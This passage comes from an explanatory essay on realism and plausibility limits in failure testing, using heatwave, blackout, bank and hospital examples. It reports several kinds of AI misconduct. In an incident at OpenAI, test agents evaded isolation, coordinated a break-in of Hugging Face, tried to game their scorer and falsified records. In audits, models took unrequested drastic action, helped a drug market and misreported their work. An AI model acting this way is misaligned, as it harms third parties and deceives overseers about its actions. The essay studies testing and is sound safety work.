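In late June 2021, temperatures rose far above 40°C in parts of Oregon, Washington and British Columbia, and about 900 more people died than usual. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied the hottest day of each year, averaged over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They used the generalised extreme value distribution, a standard model for yearly maxima:

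$$P(T\le x)=\exp\Big\{-\Big[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\Big]^{-1/\xi}\Big\}$$

where $T$ is the year's highest temperature, $\mu$ sets the general level and rises with global warming, $\sigma$ sets the spread and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. If $\xi$ is negative, temperatures have an upper limit of $\mu-\sigma/\xi$. The data up to 2020 gave a $\xi$ of about −0.4 and an upper limit of 35.5°C, with an uncertainty of 1.3°C either way. In 2021 the region reached 39.7°C, which was 5.7°C above the previous record.

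The model fit the earlier years very well but gave the heatwave a probability of zero. *Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* also reports temperatures far above the limits of such fits. "Our standard methods of evaluation didn't work," van Oldenborgh, one of Philip's co-authors, said in E&E News' *Heat wave ‘virtually impossible’ without climate change*.

Philip and colleagues also tried excluding every version of the model in which the heatwave was impossible. This moved $\xi$ to about −0.2, which doubles the distance from $\mu$ to the upper limit for a given spread. This fit matched the earlier years noticeably worse and still made the heatwave rarer than once in 10,000 years. When they instead added the 2021 temperature to the data, the estimate was about once in 1,000 years. A backward check can't use either result, because both depend on knowing that the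 heatwave happened.

A distance measure based on temperature would probably have rejected the heatwave as well, because the gap between the old and new records is three to four times $\sigma$, even in the fit that includes 2021. But a measure based on the weather pattern would probably have accepted it. About 1% of the June and July patterns in earlier years closely resembled that of 28 June, a typical share for this type of pattern. Philip and colleagues conclude that the circulation was probably not exceptional, although the temperatures were.

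Before the heatwave, climate experts would probably have disagreed about whether such an event was realistic. The region's hottest days were warming about twice as fast as the world as a whole, but the experts' standard statistical model ruled out 39.7°C. Even afterwards, Philip and colleagues left open whether the heatwave was very bad luck or the result of feedbacks that the model lacked.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

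On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply after a rapid rise in voltage. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, reports in its briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) that three large groups of generators disconnected within 20 seconds. Together they had been producing about 2,000 megawatts. Spain then lost its whole load, 25,638 megawatts according to Digital Substation.

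Grid operators prepare for a list of credible contingencies, such as the sudden loss of one large power station. Their automatic defence plans, which disconnect customers when generation falls short, are good evidence of what they considered credible. The plans disconnected customers on 28 April but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was high voltage. Kurmayer notes in *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes* that past blackouts typically followed a sharp drop in voltage. ENTSO-E now recommends updating the plans to handle fast voltage changes.

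No one appears to have published a realism score for this blackout based on earlier data, but a likelihood model that treated generator failures as independent would almost certainly have rejected it. The failures shared a cause, as did those of the five purchasing agents running on the same language model. High voltage made generators disconnect, and each disconnection removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down.

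A distance measure's result for the Iberian blackout would depend on when the scenario starts. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel described a typical spring day, with renewable generation following its usual pattern. A scenario starting from the morning's conditions would have passed easily. S&P Global's *Spain blackout probe to focus on reasons for overvoltage* (2025) describes two periods of power swings in the last half hour before the collapse, so a scenario starting then would have looked less ordinary. The collapse was very different from any earlier European blackout, so a measure based on past blackouts would have rated it unrealistic.

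The individual steps would probably have looked natural, since none required anyone to behave strangely. Operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the power swings. This worked but also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Many renewable generators ran in a mode that didn't respond to voltage, and staff had to manually connect the equipment that lowers it.

If the operators had asked an expert specifically about high voltage, the expert would probably have called the cascade possible. ENTSO-E (2026) describes the remedies as already technologically deployable, which suggests that engineers understood the physics. But someone would have had to ask, and a reviewer who multiplied the probabilities of a long chain of steps might still have dismissed the scenario. The recommendations in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* include attention to the consequences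 of high voltage, but they come from a talk given almost a year after the event, so they can't settle what experts would have said before it.

### The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, without any human telling them to, found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

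The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI had not included that check.

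No one has published realism scores for this incident either. A likelihood model fitted to agents working alone would have treated their actions as independent, so it would have assigned a near-zero probability to 700 of them acting together. A small simulation might never have produced the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never joined the main message board.

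The distance result depends on the data's cutoff date. OpenAI's technical report traces the first related episode to 8 May, so a measure fitted in April would have had nothing similar in its reference set. By 7 July, agents had exchanged unauthorised messages, reached the internet and overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. With a cutoff on that date, an attack on another company would still have been new, but much less so.

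The check also depends on whose data it uses. One OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp its importance. In late June, on-call staff had linked an alert to a test run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

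A language model judging naturalness would probably have flagged the agents' transcripts as artificial, as such judges have done with real but harmful conversations. The tasks might also have made the transcripts look artificial. Of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, many of which were impossible. A reviewer could easily have taken an impossible task for a clumsy trap set by the tester, but OpenAI and the makers of the test had included these tasks by mistake.

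Cotra's expectations are the best available evidence on expert review. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she got wrong before the investigation, even though she already knew that an attack had taken place. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately or had started from a single agent, and that they were looking for answer keys. She didn't foresee the extent of their messaging, their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group, or their efforts to alter records. She is one specialist, and nobody had asked her for a probability. Still, if she underestimated the scale after the event, experts reviewing a generated version beforehand would probably have rejected it as exaggerated.

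The attack shows that AI agents can coordinate a large break-in without human direction, but it provides much less evidence about how often this would happen. The 700 agents took part in one event, and the earlier episodes in OpenAI's account aren't independent cases because they involved the same company and much of the same infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The incident gives testers a reason to revisit their plausibility limits, but they can't calculate an annual rate from it.

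The records also need checking before anyone uses them as a reference set. In about 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The falsifications the researchers noticed were small tests, but larger ones might have been harder to find.

### Hindsight and selection

Analysts who know what happened can choose a model that would have predicted it. For example, it is obvious after the blackout that the model should include voltage, and after the attack that it should include messages between agents. Analysts should therefore choose the variables, the model and the plausibility limit before looking at the failure. Zhan and colleagues did something similar with their smart-home agents when they locked a risk profile before the evaluation. The profile predicted failures better than a simpler baseline in all eleven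 held-out sessions.

An analyst can fit a model using only data from before a blackout, but experts can't forget that the blackout happened. A language model has the same problem if its training data include news of the event. The training data of a model trained after August 2026 may include reports of the attack on Hugging Face, so if it rated a similar scenario as realistic, that would be little evidence that it can judge realism. A model trained on older data would give a fairer test.

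Three failures are also too few to estimate how often a measure wrongly rejects failures that happened. If it rejects all three, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 29% to 100%.

These three are also well known largely because they surprised people, which biases the rejection rate upwards. Suppose a measure would have rejected 5 of 100 real failures. If the press covers all 5 of those and only 5 of the other 95, an analyst who works from press reports will estimate that the measure wrongly rejects 50% of real failures rather than 5%. The hospital group could avoid this bias by scoring every shortage in its records for the past ten years.

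Philip and colleagues discuss a similar effect. The heatwave covered an area equal to about 1.5% of the world's land, so there are roughly 60 places where one of the same size could have occurred. If each place has such an event once in 1,000 years, one should happen somewhere about every 15 years. A model that gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 can therefore be well calibrated even though the event happened. The same argument can't defend the fit to the data up to 2020, which gave the heatwave a probability of zero, because the probability across all 60 places would also be zero.

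### Why wrong admissions are harder to count

A failure that has happened was clearly possible, so a realism measure that rejects it is wrong. It is harder to tell when a measure wrongly accepts a scenario, because a scenario that hasn't happened may be impossible or merely rare.

Suppose the ordering spiral has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The hospitals would then have a 99% chance of going ten years without one, so ten years without one would barely help distinguish a rare spiral from an impossible one. The group would need about 3,000 years without a spiral to be 95% confident that the annual probability is below 1 in 1,000. Three hundred hospitals could accumulate those years in a decade, but only if their risks were similar and independent, which is unlikely if they use the same agents.

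A forward check, which tests whether a generated failure recurs, helps only a little. If the failure doesn't recur, it may be a simulator artefact that was wrongly counted as realistic, or it may happen only some of the time. A failure that occurs in half of all runs will be absent from four runs in a row about 6% of the time. Even if the failure does recur, its conditions might never arise outside the test.

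The group can test the measure on known impossibilities by planting them. It could take 100 generated weeks, alter each to break a physical limit, such as the number of hospital beds, and count how many the measure admits. If it admits 10, its wrong admission rate for that kind of fault is 10%. The rate for impossibilities that nobody has thought of could be much higher.

The share of admitted scenarios that are impossible depends on what the search returns as well as on the measure's error rates. Suppose the measure admits 10% of impossible scenarios and 90% of possible ones. If a search returns 100 impossible failures and 900 possible ones, the measure will admit 10 and 810, so about 1% of the admitted failures are impossible. If a more aggressive search returns 900 impossible failures and 100 possible ones, the measure will admit 90 of each, so half of the failures that reach the managers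 are impossible.

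## Trading severity against plausibility

A realism measure can rank the failures that a search finds, but the hospital group still has to decide how far down the ranking to go. The search will find more harm if the group considers weeks that are more unusual. For simplicity, we can define harm as the surge plus the delay, both in standard deviations. The two have a correlation of 0.8. Plausibility falls as the Mahalanobis distance $D$ from ordinary weeks increases.

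### Three ways to set up the search

Breuer and colleagues fix a plausibility limit and look for the worst harm within it. If $x$ is a week, $h(x)$ its harm and $k$ the largest distance allowed, the search is

$$\max_x\; h(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x)\le k$$

A reverse stress test starts from the harm. It fixes a level $H$ that would overwhelm the hospitals and looks for the most plausible week that reaches it:

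$$\min_x\; D(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x)\ge H$$

A weighted sum fixes neither quantity and lets the search exchange one for the other:

$$\max_x\; h(x)-\lambda\,D^2(x)$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much harm the tester will give up to lower the squared distance by 1.

Surge plus delay has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the worst harm at distance $D$ is about $1.9D$. A distance limit of 3 gives a harm of 5.7, with surge and delay both at 2.85. For a harm of 8, both must be 4, which puts the week at a distance of 4.2. Under a normal model, harm exceeds 5.7 in about 1 week in 740 and exceeds 8 in about 1 week in 80,000. The weighted sum returns the week with a harm of 5.7 when $\lambda$ is 0.316 and the one with a harm of 8 when $\lambda$ is 0.225, so the three methods agree.

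Mokinski treats the search with a plausibility limit and the reverse stress test as equivalent, and gives a formula for the answer when harm is linear and the model is normal, as in this example. The two methods can give different answers when harm stops rising. Suppose harm cannot exceed 7 because the hospitals are then full. A limit of 4 admits many weeks with a harm of 7, and the search may return any of them, including a needlessly strange one. The reverse stress test returns the nearest such week, at a distance of 3.7. A tester can avoid the problem by finding the worst harm within the limit, then looking for the most plausible week that causes it.

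Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, also describe reverse stress testing as working back from a loss, but their procedure starts from a shock to one type of asset and finds the most likely accompanying moves in the others. With a surge of 4, the most likely delay is 3.2, which gives a harm of 7.2 at a distance of 4. Starting from a harm of 7.2 instead gives a more plausible week, with both factors at 3.6 and a distance of 3.8. Their procedure therefore suits a tester who already knows which shock to worry about.

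### The frontier, with and without a cascade

The severity-plausibility frontier shows the worst severity reachable at each level of plausibility. For the hospitals it is so far a straight line, so a manager who knows the harm at a distance of 3 can easily work out the harm at other distances.

Now suppose the two agents start their ordering spiral once surge and delay add up to 6.45, which first happens at a distance of 3.4. The spiral adds 10 to the harm.

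| Distance limit | Worst harm without the spiral | Worst harm with the spiral |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 3.5 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| 4.5 | 8.5 | 18.5 |

A tester who sets the limit at 3 reports a harm of 5.7 and never sees the spiral. Raising the limit to 3.5 nearly triples the reported harm. Nobody could justify choosing 3 over 3.5, because the distances are estimates. A standard deviation estimated from a year of weekly records has a typical error of about 10%, and if the estimate were 13% too low, the spiral's true distance would be 3.0.

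The hospital group should therefore report the whole frontier rather than a single point, so that managers can see that a limit of 3 falls just short of a large jump. A reverse stress test alone would not reveal the jump either, because every threshold between 6.5 and 16.4 returns the same week, at a distance of 3.4.

Drawing the frontier takes one search for each limit, and any of these searches may miss the worst week. The frontier is therefore a lower estimate of the harm possible at each distance. A group that can't run enough searches for a full frontier should at least repeat the search at one or two looser limits.

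### What a weighted sum skips

Varying $\lambda$ draws the same curve when there is no spiral, but misses part of it when there is one. With the spiral, any $\lambda$ between about 0.28 and 1.37 gives the week in which the spiral starts. A larger $\lambda$ gives a nearly ordinary week, at a distance below 0.7, so raising $\lambda$ from 1.36 to 1.37 lowers the harm from 16.4 to 1.3. No value of $\lambda$ gives a week at a distance between 0.7 and 3.4, so the tester cannot obtain the harm of 5.7 at distance 3.

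The reason is that each $\lambda$ is the slope of a straight line on a graph of harm against squared distance. The search slides this line upwards to the last position where it still touches the frontier. There, the line can touch a part of the frontier that bulges upwards, but not the inside of a dent.

A serious failure can lie in such a dent. Suppose the supplier's whole ordering system collapses at a distance of 4.5, which adds another 20 to the harm. The line now runs from the nearly ordinary weeks to the collapse and passes well above the start of the spiral, so no $\lambda$ returns the spiral. The conditions that start the spiral occur in about 1 week in 3,000, and those for the collapse in about 1 in 290,000. The managers would therefore hear about the collapse but not about a failure that is roughly 100 times as likely.

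The result also depends on the scale used for plausibility. If the tester penalises the distance rather than its square, the total is $(1.9-\lambda)D$ even without any cascade. The search then goes to the most extreme week the simulator allows when $\lambda$ is below 1.9, and stays at an average week when $\lambda$ is above 1.9. Searches with a plausibility limit avoid this problem because they depend only on how the weeks rank, so squaring the distance changes nothing as long as the tester squares the limit too.

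### Several failures that are almost equally plausible

*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) searches for the most probable scenario that would push a bank's capital ratio down to a chosen threshold. This ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Each scenario combines a level of geopolitical risk with economic shocks, such as changes in interest rates and commodity prices. A model converts the scenario into default rates and losses on the bank's loans to companies, and then into the capital ratio.

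If the ratio changes smoothly, the most plausible failure only just reaches the threshold, so it is usually mild. This is because a slightly milder version of any deeper loss would be more probable and would still breach the threshold. This reasoning fails in a cascade, where the ratio can jump past the threshold.

Hurlin and colleagues also return a set of other scenarios that cause the failure and are almost as plausible. In the hospitals' terms, with a normal model and $x^\star$ as the most plausible week that reaches the harm $H$, the set is

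$$\{x:\; h(x)\ge H,\;\; D^2(x)\le D^2(x^\star)+\varepsilon\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. With $\varepsilon=2$, every week in the set has at least 37% of the probability density of $x^\star$. For a harm of 8, that includes a week with a surge of 4.4 and a delay of 3.6, which is much the same story as 4 and 4. But suppose that an unrelated fault in the supplier's payment system could also cause a harm of 8, at a distance of 4.4. Its density is about 45% of that of $x^\star$, so it belongs in the set. A test that returned only $x^\star$ would leave the hospitals with extra stock and no backup for payments.

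The set contains infinitely many scenarios, so the method reduces it to a list, typically of 5 to 12. It runs the search from many starting points to find separate routes to failure, then samples variations around each. The list begins with the most plausible scenario. Each further entry is the candidate farthest from those already on the list, so near-duplicates drop out. The list is not a representative sample, because this rule favours candidates at the edges of the set, which tend to be the least plausible.

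Another step takes increasing levels of geopolitical risk and identifies the economic conditions that would cause the failure at each level. The hospital group could do the same with demand. Reaching a harm of 8 takes a delay of 6 with a surge of 2 (distance 7.6), a delay of 5 with a surge of 3 (distance 5.3), or a delay of 4 with a surge of 4 (distance 4.2). A manager can infer that an ordinary winter surge is very unlikely to overwhelm the hospitals without a separate problem with deliveries. The framework is entirely theoretical so far, with no results for an actual bank, so we don't yet know how many distinct routes such a set would contain in practice.

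### Choosing the weight after training

A learned scenario generator usually has the weight between threat and realism built into its training, so a tester who wants a different balance has to train it again. Nie and colleagues avoid this by training two versions of a traffic model, one that favours collisions and one that favours realistic driving. The user then blends the two networks' internal parameters:

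$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

$\lambda$ runs from 0 for the realistic version to 1 for the aggressive one. The blended network generates several paths for another vehicle, and the method picks the one with the best weighted total of threat and realism.

The generator was tested against a car that repeats its recorded path and against one controlled by a trained driving policy. The penalty measures unnatural behaviour, so lower values are better.

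| Weight on threat | Collisions, recorded path | Penalty | Collisions, trained driver | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 0.33 | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.48 | 13.7% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 76.2% | 1.43 | 28.4% | 1.47 |

Against the recorded path, the first half of the range of weights raises the collision rate by 34 percentage points and the penalty by 0.15, while the second half raises them by 26 points and 0.95. Against the trained driver, the penalty rises by about the same amount per extra point of collisions in both halves, and the middle setting is barely more dangerous than the mildest. A weight that balances severity and plausibility well for one system under test may therefore be a poor choice for another.

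The balance also depends on the realism measure. CAT, the older generator that favours near-collisions, has a penalty of 8.9 against the recorded path, about six times that of the new method at full threat. But the accelerations of CAT's vehicles are more realistic, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.56 from those in recorded traffic, compared with 2.10 for the new method at full threat.

Changing the weight later is convenient, but it doesn't remove the problem with dents in the frontier, because the final choice among the proposed paths still uses a weighted sum. The mathematical guarantee for blending also assumes that the rewards are smooth and bulge upwards near the trained solutions, and a cascade would violate both conditions.

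### Measuring the exchange in audits of language models

Ahlqvist and colleagues had an auditor revise each of its moves to look more like real use, and measured both realism and severity. Their severity score was the average "concerning" rating from two judge models, converted from a scale of 1 to 10 to a scale of 0 to 1. As realism improved, the concerning score rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5, by 0.43 points on the original scale.

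Another version of the method, with eleven rounds of revision and a different auditor, gave similar results for Claude models. The concerning score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for Haiku 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6. The rise for Opus 4.7, from 0.14 to 0.16, was small enough to be noise.

The revisions softened the audits in similar ways for every target, so the difference comes from how the models respond. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary audits was often drastic action that nobody had requested, such as contacting a regulator. The number of its audits that scored high for such initiative fell from 13 to 5 because the revised scenarios seldom created the emergency that had provoked it. The drop was almost the same in audits that still followed their instructions closely, so it can't be explained by audits drifting off the subject.

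Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, became more compliant when the harm looked like routine work. The number of audits in which it scored highly for going along with harmful requests rose from 4 to 19. In one scenario, the model was deployed as a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. It refused throughout the ordinary audit, where the instructions made this explicit. In the revised audit, the instructions resembled those of a normal online shop, and the model searched for sellers and returned a ranked table, then stopped a turn later. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work in the longer audits. For instance, it claimed to have sent a notice to two people when it had no way of sending email.

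Loosening a plausibility limit can never lower the highest severity that a perfect search would find, since every scenario the stricter limit allows is still allowed. For the three models whose scores rose, the ordinary audits were on average both less realistic and less severe than the revised ones, so they must have been well short of the frontier. A tester who is short of the frontier can improve both realism and severity at once, and has to trade one for the other only when the search reaches it.

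Revising every move is expensive, and the same money could pay for a longer search. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested longer searches on 50 seed instructions and three of the targets. They raised the auditor's limit from 30 turns to 235 and let it go back and try other approaches. This produced a median of 8 branches for Sonnet 4.6, 9 for Opus 4.8 and 5 for GPT-5.5. The budgets were only roughly equal. The longer searches cost 59% to 81% as much as the revised audits, but 10% to 30% more than them after a correction for text that the models could reuse at a lower price.

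In all three models, the worst branch of the longer search showed more concerning behaviour than the revised audit but was on average far less realistic. Even the most realistic branch was less realistic than the revised audits. In the table, the worst-branch scores for concerning behaviour include only branches that stayed close to their instructions.

| Target | Concerning, ordinary audit | Concerning, worst branch | Win rate, most realistic branch | Win rate, revised audit |
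|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.2% | 5.5% |

The longer search's advantage in severity is less certain than its disadvantage in realism. When branches that had drifted from their instructions were excluded, the revised audits of Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35, almost the same as the worst branch's 0.36. Picking the highest of several scores also favors branches that the judges scored too high. If eight branches all deserved a score of 0.20 and the judges' typical error were 0.10, the highest of the eight scores would average about 0.34. The win rates in the table avoid this problem because they come from separate real transcripts, but the choice of the worst branch was not corrected for it. The concerning scores were also not checked against human ratings.

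They advise spending extra money on longer searches when the aim is to draw out as much misbehaviour as possible, because current models rarely seem to adjust their behaviour to a test. For anyone who suspects that a model does, they recommend more realistic audits. A tester could also do both and publish the results side by side, which would give two rough points towards plotting a frontier between severity and plausibility.

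### Grounds for a limit when failure rates are known

A frontier shows which failures each limit would include, but the hospitals still have to choose which ones to prepare for. If they know how often failures occur, they can base that choice on expected harm, the cost of the response or a regulator's convention.

To calculate expected harm, the group multiplies each failure's frequency by its cost, then ignores the failures that add little to the total. Suppose a spiral costs £2 million. Under the normal model, the conditions that start it occur in 1 week in 3,000, so its expected cost is about £35,000 a year. Under the fat-tailed Student distribution from earlier, they occur in about 1 week in 230, and the expected cost is about £450,000 a year. A few years without those conditions wouldn't show which model is right. Expected harm also treats one loss that would close a hospital as equal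 to many small losses with the same total, and few managers would accept that.

Basing the limit on the cost of the response avoids some of this, because the group needs to know only whether the frequency is above a break-even point. The order cap from the earlier example, at £1,000 a year, is worth having if the spiral occurs more than once in 2,000 years, while a reserve warehouse at £100,000 a year is worth having only if the spiral occurs more than once in 20. Under the normal model, these frequencies correspond to distances of 4.3 and 3.1. However, this method gives a different limit for every response, and nobody can price a response to a failure that the search has not yet found. It is also open to abuse, since a supplier that bears none of the harm to patients would find almost any precaution too expensive.

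When a regulator sets the threshold by convention, no institution can choose a lenient one for itself. For its 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to identify geopolitical events that could reduce their main capital measure by at least 3 percentage points. This fixes the severity and leaves each bank to find a plausible cause. The number is easy to apply but arbitrary, and the same fall is much more serious for a bank that starts close to its legal minimum. Hurlin and colleagues suggest instead using the legal minimum of 4.5% plus the required buffers, which at least ties the threshold to a consequence.

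Even a simple convention can be misread. A fall of 300 basis points would take a bank with a capital ratio of 15% down to 12%. The formula that Hurlin and colleagues offer as a counterpart multiplies the starting ratio by 0.97, which takes it only to 14.55%. A bank that used this formula would look for a far milder crisis.

The hospital group should set separate distance limits for searching and for acting. Simulating a week takes little compute, so the group can search well beyond any distance at which it expects to spend money, then compare each failure's frequency with the break-even point of the cheapest response. In this example, searching out to a distance of 4.5 would find both the spiral and the collapse.

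## Setting the plausibility limit for systems that have never failed

Comparing a failure's frequency with a precaution's break-even point requires an estimate of that frequency. The hospital group's two purchasing agents have never started an ordering spiral, so the group has no failures to count. It can still learn something from the weeks without a spiral, but how much depends on why none has occurred.

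A manager who reads "no failures to date" can't tell whether the agents have run for years or for only a few weeks. Even if they have run for years, the developer may have replaced their language model last month, in which case the record is for a system that no longer exists.

### What a clean record proves

If every run has the same probability $p$ of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more is

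$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean runs, the group can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That limit still allows frequent failures. If the agents handle 1,000 orders a day, 10,000 orders take ten days, and a fault that occurs every three or four days on average has about a 5% chance of not appearing in that time.

The runs also have to be independent. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 different weeks, each simulated 100 times, and failure depends mainly on the week, the bound is closer to 3 in 100. Agents that share a language model add even less independent evidence, because they share its faults.

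Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined what testers can conclude from software that has never failed. They assume that failures strike at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. The chance that the software survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is then

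$$P(\text{no failure for another } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After one year without a failure, a system has an even chance of completing a second and only a 1 in 11 chance of completing another ten. Establishing an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing would take a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who already believes that the software is very reliable will calculate a much higher probability, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

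Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure. Testing faster than real time helps if the system is slow. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only 1.32 years of testing.

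On a quiet day the purchasing agents place few orders, so the hospital group could simulate years of orders fairly quickly. In a spiral they place hundreds of orders an hour, and the simulated supplier would react only in ways its programmers had thought of.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove faults that had little effect on reliability.

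### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

A test that records only a pass or a fail leaves out how likely the system was to fail. A language model may refuse a dangerous request even though it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more requests than its testers sent.

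They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they find that roughly

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

and they fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The formula then predicts 1 in 100 for the worst prompt in 10,000, and 1 in 10 for the worst in 100,000. A small test would have shown no failures at all, although the danger was growing quickly with the number of prompts.

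When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, 34% of their forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. They forecast for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask and attackers adapt.

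Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, remove one weakness of that work. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of replies to each prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration:

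$$P(\text{harm}\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}\,h(x)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a reply, $p$ is the original model, $q$ is the altered one, and $h$ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They also sent the same 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but with 74% at least once in the 10,000 tries. Rewording also mattered. One request had a $5\times10^{-12}$ probability of getting a harmful reply from Phi-4, while the most effective of 25 innocent-looking rewordings had a probability of 0.15%. A tester who precisely estimates the risk of one prompt may therefore learn little about the risk of another.

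The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates, without using the weights, how often prompts from a stated distribution make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates of this kind can collapse when the altered model seldom takes a route to failure that the original model would take. None of this work covers a loop between two agents, which the hospital group most needs to know about.

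### Short records and stale ones

When a system has little operating history, people tend to rely on the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record is weak evidence. If a developer's method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten faultless purchasing agents from the same company would therefore leave about an 8% chance that the eleventh falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones in every way that matters, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

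An outdated record is more useful when the system is a language model, because the developer can replay it with the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took conversations that users had held with an older model, deleted the last reply and had the new model write a new one. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts of how often the misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

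One forecast was much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, and it did so 21 times as often as forecast. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the rate of each kind of misbehaviour would not change. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by half or more, which is where a forecast is most useful. The largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, which engineers may be able to remove. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still probably not appear in a replay of 1 million, and replaying old conversations can't test abilities that the old model lacked.

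The hospital group could replay last year's stock lists with the new model in the same way. The replay would work well for the first order of the week. After that, the new agent's orders would differ from the recorded ones, so the supplier's recorded answers would no longer apply.

### Keeping every model the data cannot rule out

A plausibility limit depends on the baseline model, and a short record is compatible with many baseline models. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) suggests that a cautious decision maker should guard against the alternatives that a statistician with the same data could easily mistake for the baseline.

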